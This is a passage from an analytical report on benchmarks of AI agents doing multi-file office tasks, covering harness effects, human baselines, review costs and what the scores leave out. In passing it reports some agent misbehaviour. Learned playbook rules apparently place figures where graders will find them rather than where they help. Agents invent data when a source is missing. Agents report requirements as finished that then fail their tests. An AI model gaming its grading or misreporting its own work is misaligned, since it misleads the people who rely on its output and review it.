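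But the low rate could also be accurate. An agent may write a program that calculates a figure once and inserts it into every file, so the files agree even if the figure is wrong. This is fairly likely, because agents in the workflow study used programs for 93.8% of their work, even for visual tasks such as making slides.

This seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap between wrong facts and recorded disagreements. If so, multi-file work lowers scores partly because one mistake can appear in more places, while agents are reasonably good at carrying a figure from one file to another. Liu and colleagues could check this in their saved outputs by comparing each wrong figure with the same quantity in the other deliverables. If the other files usually contained the correct figure, the classification would be missing disagreements.

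That comparison still wouldn't show that the number of files caused the original error. The wrong gross margin in the NVIDIA briefing came from a task with one source and one output, and a cross-office task can contain many mistakes of the same kind.

### Tests that would isolate the causes

Most of the evidence on causes comes from people, programs or models classifying failures after the event. The experiments are few and narrow. The Treasury tests showed that supplying the right pages and better text raises scores, the workflow study tried its remedies on only a few tasks, and DELEGATE-52 tests repeated edits but not native office files. More specific tests are possible for each proposed cause:

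| Proposed cause | Evidence so far | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that spread | Failures classified afterwards | Correct one intermediate figure and let the agent continue |
| Omitted content | Failures classified afterwards | List the points that the deliverable must cover, without giving their contents |
| Wrong facts and calculations | Classified failures; tests with better source material | Put the same facts in one file or several, but always ask for one workbook |
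| Invented data | Individual cases; one small experiment | Make one source unreadable and see whether the agent reports it |
| Losing track of files | Classified failures; the cause is conjecture | Give the agent an up-to-date list of files and changes after each step |
| Superficial checking | Classified failures; the cause is conjecture | Tell the agent which formulas or totals fail a check, but not how to fix them |
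| Damaging edits | Experiment on text files; classified failures in office files | Repeat reversible edits on native office files |

To test how errors spread in the hospital task, a researcher could pause the agent after it calculates the available bed-days. In half of the runs where the agent has counted the closed bed and written 120, the researcher corrects the figure to 90. The agent then completes the workbook and report. The difference in scores on the later work between corrected and uncorrected runs measures how much damage the mistake causes beyond the marks lost on the bed count itself.

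Some of these tests give the agent extra information or time, which might improve its work for unrelated reasons. A fair comparison would give the other runs the same token limit and number of pauses. For the file list, the other runs could receive an equally long message that does not identify which files have changed.

Researchers would also have to test each remedy on single-file and multi-file versions of the same assignment. If better checks raised both scores by 20 points, they would be worth having, but the gap between the scores would stay the same. Researchers can identify a reason for the fall only from a remedy that helps more on the multi-file version.

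## What the software around the model changes

Giving an agent a list of changed files or a report of failed checks changes the harness but not the model. Researchers have run the same model in different harnesses to see how much such changes can matter. Some found no detectable difference in scores, while others found gaps of more than 50 points.

### What a harness controls

The harness determines how an agent reads and writes files. It may offer a fixed set of operations, such as setting a cell's value, or a command line where the agent can write its own programs. The Excel add-ins tested in *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, instead edit the workbook the user has open.

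The harness also controls what the model can still see late in a task, because it has to shorten or drop older material when the context window fills up. Even small choices about what to keep can affect scores. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* reports that the HY-3 model's score on coding tasks rose by 3.8 points in one harness and 1.9 in another when its earlier reasoning was passed back to it at each turn.

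Some harnesses leave planning and checking to the model. Others impose a routine, such as DeepAgent's written to-do list. A harness could also prevent the agent from finishing until every requested file exists.

The harness ends the run when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches a limit. The version of mini-SWE-agent used for EvoCowork stops after 80 calls to the model or two million tokens. It recognises the finishing signal only on the first line of output from a successful command. An agent that is still gathering evidence when the run reaches a limit may leave no deliverable.

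### Fixed tools or a command line

In DocOps, Jiang and colleagues compared a fixed set of document tools (DocTools) with three harnesses that let the agent run its own code. These are some of the pass rates:

| Model | DocTools | Terminus-2 | Codex | Codex with skills | Claude Code | Claude Code with skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.8% | 52.4% | 64.8% | 67.1% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 41.9% | – | – | 55.2% | 51.9% |
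| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.7% | 46.7% | 40.0% | 42.4% | 43.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.5% | 47.6% | 24.8% | 21.0% | 38.6% | 42.4% |

GPT-5.5 scores 53 points higher in Codex with skills (written instructions for handling each file format) than in DocTools. The skills account for only about two of those points.

The tools may not account for all the rest of the gap, because DocTools had a small fixed number of steps, while Terminus-2 allowed 200 turns. Some agents may have failed with DocTools because they ran out of steps, even though the tools could have made the required edit. Giving both harnesses the same limit would show how much of the gap comes from the tools.

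The gap between two models also varies widely across the other harnesses. GPT-5.5 beats Qwen3.6-27B by 5 points in Terminus-2 and by 40 in Codex. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.5 and Codex, so they may suit each other particularly well. But a vendor's own harness isn't always the best choice. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared model-harness pairings on three benchmarks of terminal and professional work, and the best harness for Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models changed from one benchmark to another.

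### What written skills add

The skills in DocOps are Anthropic's published instructions for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. They helped some mid-sized open models in Claude Code, raising Qwen3.5-27B's pass rate by 7.1 points and Gemma4-31B's by 6.7. They didn't consistently help stronger models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each gained 2.4 points in Codex, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.3 in Claude Code. Results were also mixed for the weakest models, with Qwen3.5-9B losing half a point in Claude Code and gaining 2.4 in Codex.

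Skills raised the open models' scores by an average of only 2.4 points in Claude Code and 0.9 in Codex, so Jiang and colleagues seem to overstate the effect when they call skills a strong catalyst for mid-tier open models. Skills also raised average token use by 11% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some agents follow the written procedures even when a task needs another approach.

Skills add about two points at each of the three single-document levels but only 0.1 points on multi-document tasks, averaged over the 20 pairings of model and harness that the team tested with and without skills. This may be because each skill covers a single format, while multi-document tasks also require the agent to carry information between files. The evidence for a difference is weak, though, because two points on the 60 multi-document tasks is little more than one extra task per pairing.

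### Missing files in EvoCowork

GLM 5.3's overall score on EvoCowork ranges from 22.2 to 42.3 across four harnesses, while Sonnet 5's ranges only from 32.5 to 38.1. The table compares these scores with how often Liu and colleagues found a required file missing or empty. The last column estimates the average score on tasks where the agent delivered every required file, assuming the other tasks scored zero.

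| Model and harness | Overall score | Files missing, all tasks | Files missing, cross-office | Estimated score with all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 42.3 | 12% | 5% | 48 |
| GLM 5.3, mini-SWE-agent | 39.4 | 25% | 27% | 53 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenCode | 25.0 | 55% | 87% | 56 |
| GLM 5.3, OpenHands | 22.2 | 56% | 52% | 51 |
| Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 33.9 | 12% | 10% | 38 |
| Sonnet 5, mini-SWE-agent | 38.1 | 24% | 20% | 50 |
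| Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 32.5 | 17% | 27% | 39 |
| Sonnet 5, OpenHands | 36.7 | 10% | 12% | 41 |

For GLM 5.3, missing files could account for most of the difference between harnesses. Counting only complete deliveries shrinks the 20-point range to about 8 points and moves Claude Code from first place to last. This adjustment probably inflates the scores for OpenCode and OpenHands, because the tasks on which an agent delivers every file are likely to be easier than average. Even so, GLM 5.3 clearly could do far more of this work than its scores in those two harnesses suggest.

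Sonnet 5, by contrast, scored highest in mini-SWE-agent even though it left out the most files there, so that harness seems to have improved the content of the files the model did deliver.

The files may also be missing for different reasons. On cross-office tasks, GLM 5.3 averaged 377,000 tokens in OpenCode and 1.23 million in Claude Code, which suggests that many OpenCode runs ended early. In OpenHands it used about 1.6 million tokens and still left out a required file on half the tasks. A better stopping rule might help in OpenCode, while in OpenHands the agent might need to save its files earlier.

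### Why some comparisons find little difference

On WorkBuddy's Office tasks, scores for five of the seven models differed by less than two points between CodeBuddy Code and Claude Code, and the median change was 0.86 points. GPT-5.5 changed the most, scoring 4.1 points higher in Claude Code. That gain put it first there, while Claude Opus 4.8 was first in CodeBuddy Code.

The setup left relatively little room for the two harnesses' scores to differ. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* reports using the same reasoning effort, a 200,000-token context window, and no web search in both. The scoring is also more forgiving than EvoCowork's, because a missing file loses the marks for the checks that depend on it but doesn't automatically zero the whole task. Averaging three runs also removes some of the random variation.

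Comparisons that include more harnesses tend to report larger gaps, because they usually report the difference between the best and worst harness. If scores vary randomly around the same average, the expected gap is about twice as large with five harnesses as with two. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five harnesses on business operations and found a median gap of 8.6 points. By this rule, two harnesses picked at random would differ by about four points.

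Easy tasks can also hide differences between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports two runs of 400 spreadsheet tasks in each of Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. The six runs passed between 348 and 355 tasks, and switching harness changed the outcome on about 5% of tasks, roughly as many as a rerun in the same harness did. On EvoCowork, GLM 5.3's scores in the same three harnesses differ by 17 points. Every run passed nearly 90% of the spreadsheet tasks, so a better harness had little room to raise the score. A task graded by comparing one workbook with a reference also has fewer ways to lose marks than a task that asks for six related files.

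An average over models can hide large effects on individual models. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of delegated tasks, harnesses made for end users changed the success rate by only 0.05 points compared with a bare harness, averaged across models and settings, but some pairings of model and harness gained or lost a lot. Similarly, in Tang and colleagues' results on Workspace-Bench, DeepAgent has the lowest average of the four harnesses over the seven models (39.2%), yet it produced the benchmark's best score when paired with GLM-5.1. Grok-4.3 met 36.9% of the criteria in Codex and 13.8% in DeepAgent.

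The choice of model usually matters more than the choice of harness. On Workspace-Bench, the models' averages span 27 points and the harnesses' averages span 6. On *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, the models' averages also span 27 points, but no harness moves the average by more than 0.7 points. Three identical runs of one model and harness pairing differed by up to 0.4 points, so harness effects that small could be random variation.

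Stronger models may also be less sensitive to the harness, but this depends on the pass mark. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses in how often they reached 80% of the marks (a correlation of −0.73). There was no clear relation between average score and variation in how often models got full marks (+0.16). A good model can perhaps produce a decent draft in almost any harness, but perfect work still depends on details such as whether the software lets the model check the page layout.

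### Learning from single-format tasks

If the harness affects the result this much, improving it might be an easy way to improve multi-file work. Liu and colleagues tested whether harness improvements learned on single-format tasks carry over to cross-office tasks. They used GLM 5.3 both to do the tasks and to revise the harness, starting from a version of mini-SWE-agent adapted for office work.

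The team compared two methods of revising the harness, the software around the model. ACE (agentic context engineering) leaves the program unchanged and adds advice to a *playbook*, a file of written rules that the model reads. AHE (agentic harness engineering) can change the instructions, the tools and the code that runs the agent. Both methods used 90 single-format tasks to develop revisions, with access to the agent's actions, its files and the grading results. The team used another 30 single-format tasks to select a revision, then froze each selected harness and ran it once on 60 new single-format tasks and all 60 cross-office tasks.

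ACE's playbook grew from nothing to 72 entries. AHE added seven working rules, a reminder every eight model calls, a limit on the length of command output and a broader check for whether the agent had finished. The results were:

| Harness | Single-format tasks | Change | Cross-office tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.83 | – | 28.68 | – |
| Revised by ACE | 50.73 | +4.90 | 28.70 | +0.03 |
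| Revised by AHE | 48.47 | +2.64 | 26.96 | −1.72 |

To estimate random variation, the team reran the original harness on the cross-office tasks and got a score 0.37 points lower. They treat 0.37 as the noise in one run and describe AHE's loss as about five times larger. A single rerun is a poor basis for that comparison, because even if repeat runs typically differed by two points, two runs would score within 0.37 points of each other about one time in seven. The team didn't rerun the single-format tasks, but ACE's improvement on them is less likely to be luck because it also gained 7.55 points on the 30 selection tasks.

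AHE's loss was due to a bug in its new completion check, which expected text and crashed when it received a list. This happened in 31 of the 120 final runs. In one shipping-and-tax task, the agent stopped after four model calls without saving any of the five required files.

Seventeen of the crashes were on cross-office tasks. AHE averaged 0.45 on those 17 tasks, compared with about 19 for the original harness, so the crashes lowered AHE's average over the whole set by roughly 5 points. On the other 43 tasks, AHE scored 4.87 points higher than the original. This doesn't show that a repaired AHE would gain as much, because the faulty check ran only after the model made a formatting error. Excluding the crashes therefore removes AHE runs that were already going badly but keeps such runs for the original harness.

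AHE's revision had also scored 7.03 points below the original harness on the selection tasks. Under the experiment's original rule, the team would have kept the old harness. They decided to report the revision anyway after seeing that result, but before running the final tests.

ACE is therefore the better test of transfer, and its gain on single-format tasks didn't carry over to cross-office tasks. One possible reason is that some rules in its playbook were fitted to the grading. For example, they recommend repeating key figures in tables and text boxes, where the checkers can find them, which could raise a score without making the file more useful. Most cross-office tasks also concern human resources, so the playbook may have failed to transfer to a new subject rather than to work with several files. Testing it on single-file human-resources tasks would help separate these two explanations.

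Both revisions reduced the share of final tasks with missing files, from 26.7% with the original harness to 21.7% with ACE and 18.3% with AHE. But the share with wrong facts or calculations rose from 50.8% to 54.2% with ACE and 55.8% with AHE, partly because the checkers had more files to inspect. Saving files early is evidently easier to learn than getting their contents right. Advice to save early isn't always enough, though, since the agent that omitted the cafeteria calendar had ACE's rules about creating files early and leaving time to submit.

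### Turns, tokens and results

On Workspace-Bench, agents took an average of 40.7 turns and used 563,100 tokens per task. A turn is one cycle in which the model responds or uses a tool. Tang and colleagues found that using more turns or tokens didn't reliably improve the score. GLM-5.1 met 57.7% of the criteria in Hermes with fewer than 30 turns, and 61.0% in DeepAgent with nearly 60. MiniMax-M2.7 took 58.1 turns in DeepAgent and met only 45.0%. Kimi-2.5 used more than a million tokens per task in OpenClaw but met fewer criteria there than in Hermes, where token use was generally much lower.

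Tang and colleagues attribute much of the wasted effort to agents that repeat a failing command or continue with a wrong approach. An agent that has chosen an outdated price list, for example, can spend 20 turns formatting a report based on it. Extra turns help only if the agent uses them to find missing information or correct a mistake. They fill the context window and give the agent more chances to damage a file that was already correct.

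These comparisons don't show what would happen if a particular agent had more time. Hard tasks tend to take more turns and get lower scores, which can make extra turns look harmful. Agents that give up early have the opposite effect, making extra turns look more helpful than they are. AHE's revision used 43% fewer tokens than the original harness in the final tests, but part of that reduction came from crashed runs. A fairer experiment would keep the model, tasks and harness the same and change only the limit on turns or tokens.

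### What a published score should state

Because a model can score so differently in two harnesses, its name isn't enough to identify a result. *OfficePrism* reports each score for a combination of model, harness and test package. Someone reproducing a score also needs the exact versions of the model and harness, because an update to either can change the score. The service that runs the model can matter too. In the WorkBuddy tests, HY-3 ran on its provider's own service, while the other models ran through third parties, whose settings may have affected their scores.

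Evaluators should report the settings they used, including the reasoning effort, context window size, available tools and any written skills. For a harness such as Hermes, which can save lessons from earlier sessions, they should also report whether its memory was empty at the start of each task. If it wasn't, the order of the tasks could affect the results.

Limits on an agent's run need precise definitions because different software counts different events. On EvoCowork, Claude Code was limited to 80 turns, OpenHands to 80 iterations and mini-SWE-agent to 80 model calls. Only mini-SWE-agent had a token limit, and OpenCode had no separate limit on steps. All four had the same time limit on each task, from 10 minutes to an hour.

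Evaluators also have to explain how they count failures. In the run of Sonnet 5 with mini-SWE-agent, 30 tasks needed another attempt because the model provider's service had failed, and Liu and colleagues kept the first valid result for each. That is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the fault, but retrying a task because the agent forgot a file would inflate the score. The number of complete runs and the results for individual tasks also matter, because stable overall averages can hide variation between runs. In *InfoOrgBench*'s repeated runs, a task's score changed by 5.9 points on average, even though the overall averages stayed within 0.4 points of one another.

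## How the scores compare with human work

A *human baseline* is the score people get on a benchmark's tasks when the same checker grades their work. It helps readers interpret agent scores, such as the best agent's 61.0% of criteria met on the 100-task version of Workspace-Bench. If skilled people also met about 61%, the tasks or the rubric would be the most likely obstacle, but if they met nearly all the criteria, the agent would be performing far below skilled people.

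A human baseline depends on who the people are, what tools they can use, and whether the benchmark counts a typical attempt or the best one. Workspace-Bench and OmegaUse-OfficeVal differ so much in these conditions that their human scores, 80.7% and 27.79 out of 100, measure different things.

### Experts who could use agents

Tang and colleagues recruited 20 experts for the 100-task version of Workspace-Bench. The experts received only the instructions and the workspace files but could use agents to help. They met 80.7% of the criteria. Their score didn't fall significantly on harder tasks, whereas agents working alone scored about 16 points lower on Hard tasks than on Easy ones.

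Experts and agents working together scored 80.7%, though the paper sometimes calls this the human expert level. Experts alone might have met 75% of the criteria or only 50%, depending on how much the agents helped. The result still shows that most of the criteria are achievable, and that a person with an agent scores about 20 points higher than the best agent alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute the experts' steady scores to their ability to see how different files relate. That is plausible, but the experts may also have spent longer on the hard tasks. They were new to these simulated workspaces, while a real operations manager would often remember which report was current. The experts' 80.7% may therefore understate how well the owner of such a workspace could do.

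Some of the remaining 19.3% may reflect errors by the model judge rather than by the human experts. If the judge wrongly failed 10% of the criteria the experts met and wrongly passed 10% of those they missed, experts who met 88% of the criteria would score about 80%.

### Junior workers without AI

The tasks in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* began as 1,715 requests proposed by office workers. Experts selected 100 that were realistic, long and feasible, such as reformatting a paper or calculating a payroll. The selected tasks take a junior worker 2.32 hours on average, and the longest takes more than eight.

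The team hired 20 people to do the tasks without language models. At least two people did each task, and the human baseline uses the best submission for each. Even so, the baseline scored only 27.79 out of 100 overall. It scored above 50 on 21% of the tasks and zero on 29%. The best of the five models, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 overall and above 50 on 14% of the tasks.

The benchmark also weights the scores by each task's labour time and estimated market price. Dividing those weighted totals by the maximum possible gives these shares:

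| | Average score | Score weighted by labour time | Score weighted by price | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.8% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 2.32 hours | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9% | 13.0% | 13.6% | 31 minutes | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5% | 14.9% | 15.5% | 12 minutes | $0.22 |

People and models both do worse on the longer and more expensive tasks. The human cost is the estimated market price in China, which practitioners supplied for about 20% of the tasks and experts estimated for the rest. The model cost covers only tokens, not the time someone would need to check and repair the file, and at these scores most files would need a lot of repair.

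#### What the zeros say about the rubric

The human submissions scored zero on 29% of the tasks. This is surprising because a senior expert had already checked every submission, and workers had to revise any file that didn't meet the requirements until it passed.

Zeros are easy to get because failing any usability check, such as whether the file opens or remains editable, reduces the whole task score to zero. Each task has about two of these checks. If workers had an independent 85% chance of passing each one, they would score zero on about 30% of tasks from these checks alone.

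A file that passes then earns 1, 3 or 5 points for each completed requirement and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each piece of damage. Suppose a worker earns 12 of 30 points but loses 13 for disrupting the layout. The total is −1, which the benchmark raises to zero, the same score as someone who submitted nothing.

Some of the human work may have been poor. The team concedes that the expert couldn't check every detail, and the pay scheme gave bonuses partly for speed. But the grading programs may also have rejected good work. The team corrected them by comparing their scores with experts' scores on files made by agents. People working in an office program may produce the same result with a different internal structure, which the grading programs might not accept.

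The workers' score of 27.79 is useful mainly as a reference for the models' scores under the same rules, and GLM-5.2 reached 64% of it. It doesn't mean that the workers did 28% of their job, because the rubric's standard for acceptable work evidently differed from the expert's.

Even that comparison isn't entirely fair. Taking the best of two or more human submissions raises the human score, while any bias against files made by people lowers it. The team could measure the second effect by having experts score the human submissions with the rubric and comparing their scores with the ones the programs gave. The comparison also leaves out models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it doesn't show how the strongest agents compare with junior workers.

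Agents and people also do the work in very different ways. In a separate experiment with Kimi K2.6, an agent that could only operate programs through the screen, roughly as a person does, scored 0.78, while one that could only write code scored 14.41.

### Choosing the better of two deliverables

In a *pairwise comparison*, a grader compares two deliverables for the same request and picks the better one or calls a tie. The grader has no fixed list of requirements, so a hospital workbook that reports both 80% and 96% could win even if it would fail under a rubric.

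A comparison gives a relative result, though, so one workbook can win even if both use the wrong number of beds. A win also doesn't show which requirements the deliverable met, so it is less useful than a rubric to a developer who wants to fix an agent.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pairwise comparison to test models against experienced professionals. OpenAI's benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced a deliverable for each. For a public set of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared these deliverables with the models', without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

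Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the 2025 results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Win rates were highest on tasks that take a person less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. These models are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance.

A deliverable that loses to an expert's can still be useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losses. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5 had done better than the human. They rated the rest, nearly half, as acceptable but weaker than the human's work. Two expert graders agreed on which deliverable was better 71% of the time.

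GDPval provides less evidence about multi-file work because its tasks supply an average of 1.9 reference files and require an average of 1.5 deliverables, with a median of one for both.

### The cost of checking the work

A model can produce a deliverable far faster than a person, but someone still has to decide whether to use it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the time for a person who tries a model once, reviews the result, and does the task themselves if it isn't good enough:

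T = M + R + (1 − w)H

On the 220 tasks, a person needed 404 minutes per task on average, and reviewing the model's work took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of its comparisons. If a person redoes every task that GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected total is about 360 minutes per task, including review. GPT-5 worked 90 times faster than a person, but using it made the whole job only 1.12 times faster.

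By the same formula, a model has to win about 28% of the time to make up for the time spent reviewing its output. Even if the model always won, the work would still take 113.5 minutes, most of it review, so it would be only about 3.6 times faster. Saving more time would depend mainly on quicker review, for example by having the agent show where each figure came from.

The estimate may be too pessimistic, because a reviewer can often correct a weak report instead of starting again, and managers review people's work too. It may also be too optimistic, because it assumes the reviewer notices when the model's work is unfit to use.

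A rare but costly mistake can cancel the savings. At the wages Patwardhan and colleagues use, a person's work on a task costs $361 on average, and trying GPT-5 first saves about $55. If using the model added a 1% chance of an unnoticed error that cost $5,500, the expected loss would equal the saving. The published estimates leave out such losses, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge can be large in some fields.

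### AA-Briefcase: projects that last several weeks

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a private benchmark that combines a rubric with pairwise comparisons. Its four projects, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy, together contain 91 tasks and thousands of input files. An agent works through each project week by week and produces files such as financial models and board presentations. AA-Briefcase is much closer to Workspace-Bench than GDPval is, and its projects are longer.

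The rubric measures whether the agent completed the task correctly. Separate comparisons between deliverables measure the quality of the analysis and presentation. The benchmark turns these results into an *Elo* rating. In this system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On the usual scale, a side with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of the time.

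Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives these results from July:

| Model | Combined Elo | Criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 1543 | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1501 | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1388 | 42.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol met slightly fewer criteria than Claude Sonnet 5 but had a combined rating 113 points higher, so its advantage must come from the comparisons of analysis and presentation. Sol's presentation rating was 1660, against 1471 for Kimi K3, which on the usual scale means graders would prefer Sol's presentation about three times out of four, even though Kimi K3 met more criteria. Someone who needs correct figures might therefore choose a different model from someone who needs polished slides.

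Kimi K3 rated 727 points above its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, but Artificial Analysis reports that it also cost roughly ten times as much per task. Kimi K3 cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task, compared with about 23 minutes for Opus 4.8 in an earlier report (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company calculates these times from token use, typical model speeds and the time spent running tools.

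The ratings compare models with one another, so they don't show how close any of them is to a professional. An AI model could lead by 200 points and still produce financial models that no board would accept. The rubric is more informative here, and even Claude Fable 5 missed 44% of its criteria.

### Tests closer to a job

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers completed for pay. Its *automation rate* is the share of projects on which graders judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

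This is a very large rise in 13 months, though some of it comes from the better harness software used with the newer models in the July tests. The index is demanding because the agent has to match a professional's finished work. But it covers general freelance work, so a higher score could come from improvements that have little to do with reconciling office files.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 480 tasks created by investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks belong to 33 simulated projects with shared files, and include reviewing contracts and valuing companies in a spreadsheet. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, completing 24.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that most of the tasks require a written answer, and the rest require the agent to create or edit a file. The benchmark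 therefore tests reading across files more than producing files that are consistent with each other.

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) focuses less on files and simulates 56 nine-hour workdays, each with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 colleagues. The agent has routine duties and a project that involves several departments, and only colleagues can do some parts of the project. New events keep arriving, so the agent has to change its priorities during the day. Programs check the results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited.

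An agent gets credit for a day only if it meets every requirement and breaks no prohibition. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 39 of the 56 days (69.6%) and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 31 (55.4%), but 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. If Fable 5.2's successes were independent, it would complete every day of a five-day week about one time in six (0.696⁵).

ORGWorld's simulated colleagues are probably easier to deal with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which compares benchmarks that include simulated people, reports that they follow behaviour scripts written in advance. The scripts make the days easier to repeat, but they can't include every misunderstanding or change of mind that an agent would meet in an office.

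The benchmarks differ in what they test and in what they compare the agent with:

| Benchmark | Work tested | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace-Bench | Files in a large workspace | A rubric; experts who could use agents |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Office files | A rubric; junior workers without AI |
| GDPval | Professional deliverables, usually one file | An expert's deliverable |
| AA-Briefcase | Files in projects lasting several weeks | A rubric; other models' deliverables |
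| APEX-Agents | Shared files, but mostly written answers | A rubric |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects of many kinds | A freelancer's deliverable |
| ORGWorld | Business systems, duties and colleagues | A list of requirements and prohibitions |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index and 69.6% on ORGWorld. Neither score, nor their average, measures the share of a job that the model could take over.

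### What a score leaves out

Most of the file benchmarks don't let the agent ask questions, so it may score lower than it would in an office. But it also can't lose marks for asking the wrong person or interrupting a manager too often.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) offers some evidence from software development on how much asking questions matters. It tested agents on 101 assignments in which 26 simulated colleagues held some of the requirements. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, all the requirements at the start raised the share of tests they passed by about 16 points but didn't change the share of assignments they completed.

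Missing information was therefore only one of the obstacles. Claude Opus 5.5 usually put its first question to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off a question. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests. In office work, an agent could similarly ask which bed-status policy applies and then fail to use the answer in every file.

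Employees also rely on *tacit context*, knowledge that nobody has written down. A finance assistant may know that one director wants figures in thousands, or that a certain depot always reports late. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that depend heavily on such knowledge and tasks that require communication between people. However, they tested GPT-5 with requests less than half as long as the originals, which left out details such as where to find the data, and it did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

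The scores also don't measure how serious an error is. A rubric can give a wrong heading and a wrong tax deadline the same weight, and a pairwise comparison records only which deliverable the grader preferred. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, for example, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would satisfy the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would stop satisfying the rule around the end of August 2027.

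That answer would get full marks under a rubric based only on her question. But if the sale were then delayed by eight months, she could lose the tax break because of the omission. A reviewer might also miss the omission, because everything in the answer is correct.

### Benchmarks as a guide to real work

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that benchmarks are useful because economic data arrive late. Adoption rates and productivity figures are available only after companies have bought the software and changed how they work, which can take years. A benchmark can be used to test a new model within days. Every model also gets the same assignment, whereas two offices that adopt different models will differ in many other ways.

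The better benchmarks also reflect real work. Experts gave GDPval's tasks about 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the experts' occupations, and judged 89% of the requests to be as well specified as those they would expect at work. Different benchmarks can also rank models in the same order. On both AA-Briefcase and the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8, which scored higher than GPT-5.5. The two benchmarks differ enough in their tasks and grading to make this agreement mildly reassuring, though it covers only three models.

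Scores are less reliable as estimates of how much of a job an agent can do, because a set of realistic tasks can still be a poor sample of an occupation. GDPval's public set covers 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the O\*NET database, but only 208 of the database's 1,470 specific tasks (14%). The benchmark is also limited to mainly digital occupations, and within them to self-contained assignments, which are probably the easiest parts of a job to give to an agent.

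*WorkWorlds* (2026) raises the related objection that many simulated workplaces contain only the systems and data their tasks need, so they lack a history of past operations and differences in what employees can see. In APEX-Agents, for example, every task in a project uses the same pool of material. A real analyst might lack access to the payroll file, or might have last month's version of a forecast that a colleague has already replaced. *WorkWorlds* therefore builds the company before writing the tasks.

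This makes the setting more realistic, but it doesn't show that the scores predict anything outside the benchmark. To test that, a company could give the same agents real assignments and record how long reviewers spend on each deliverable, how many they send back and what errors emerge later. If agents with higher benchmark scores needed less review and made fewer serious errors, the benchmark would be a good proxy for that kind of work. It might still be a poor proxy for work in an office where the files are messier and people expect the agent to ask questions.
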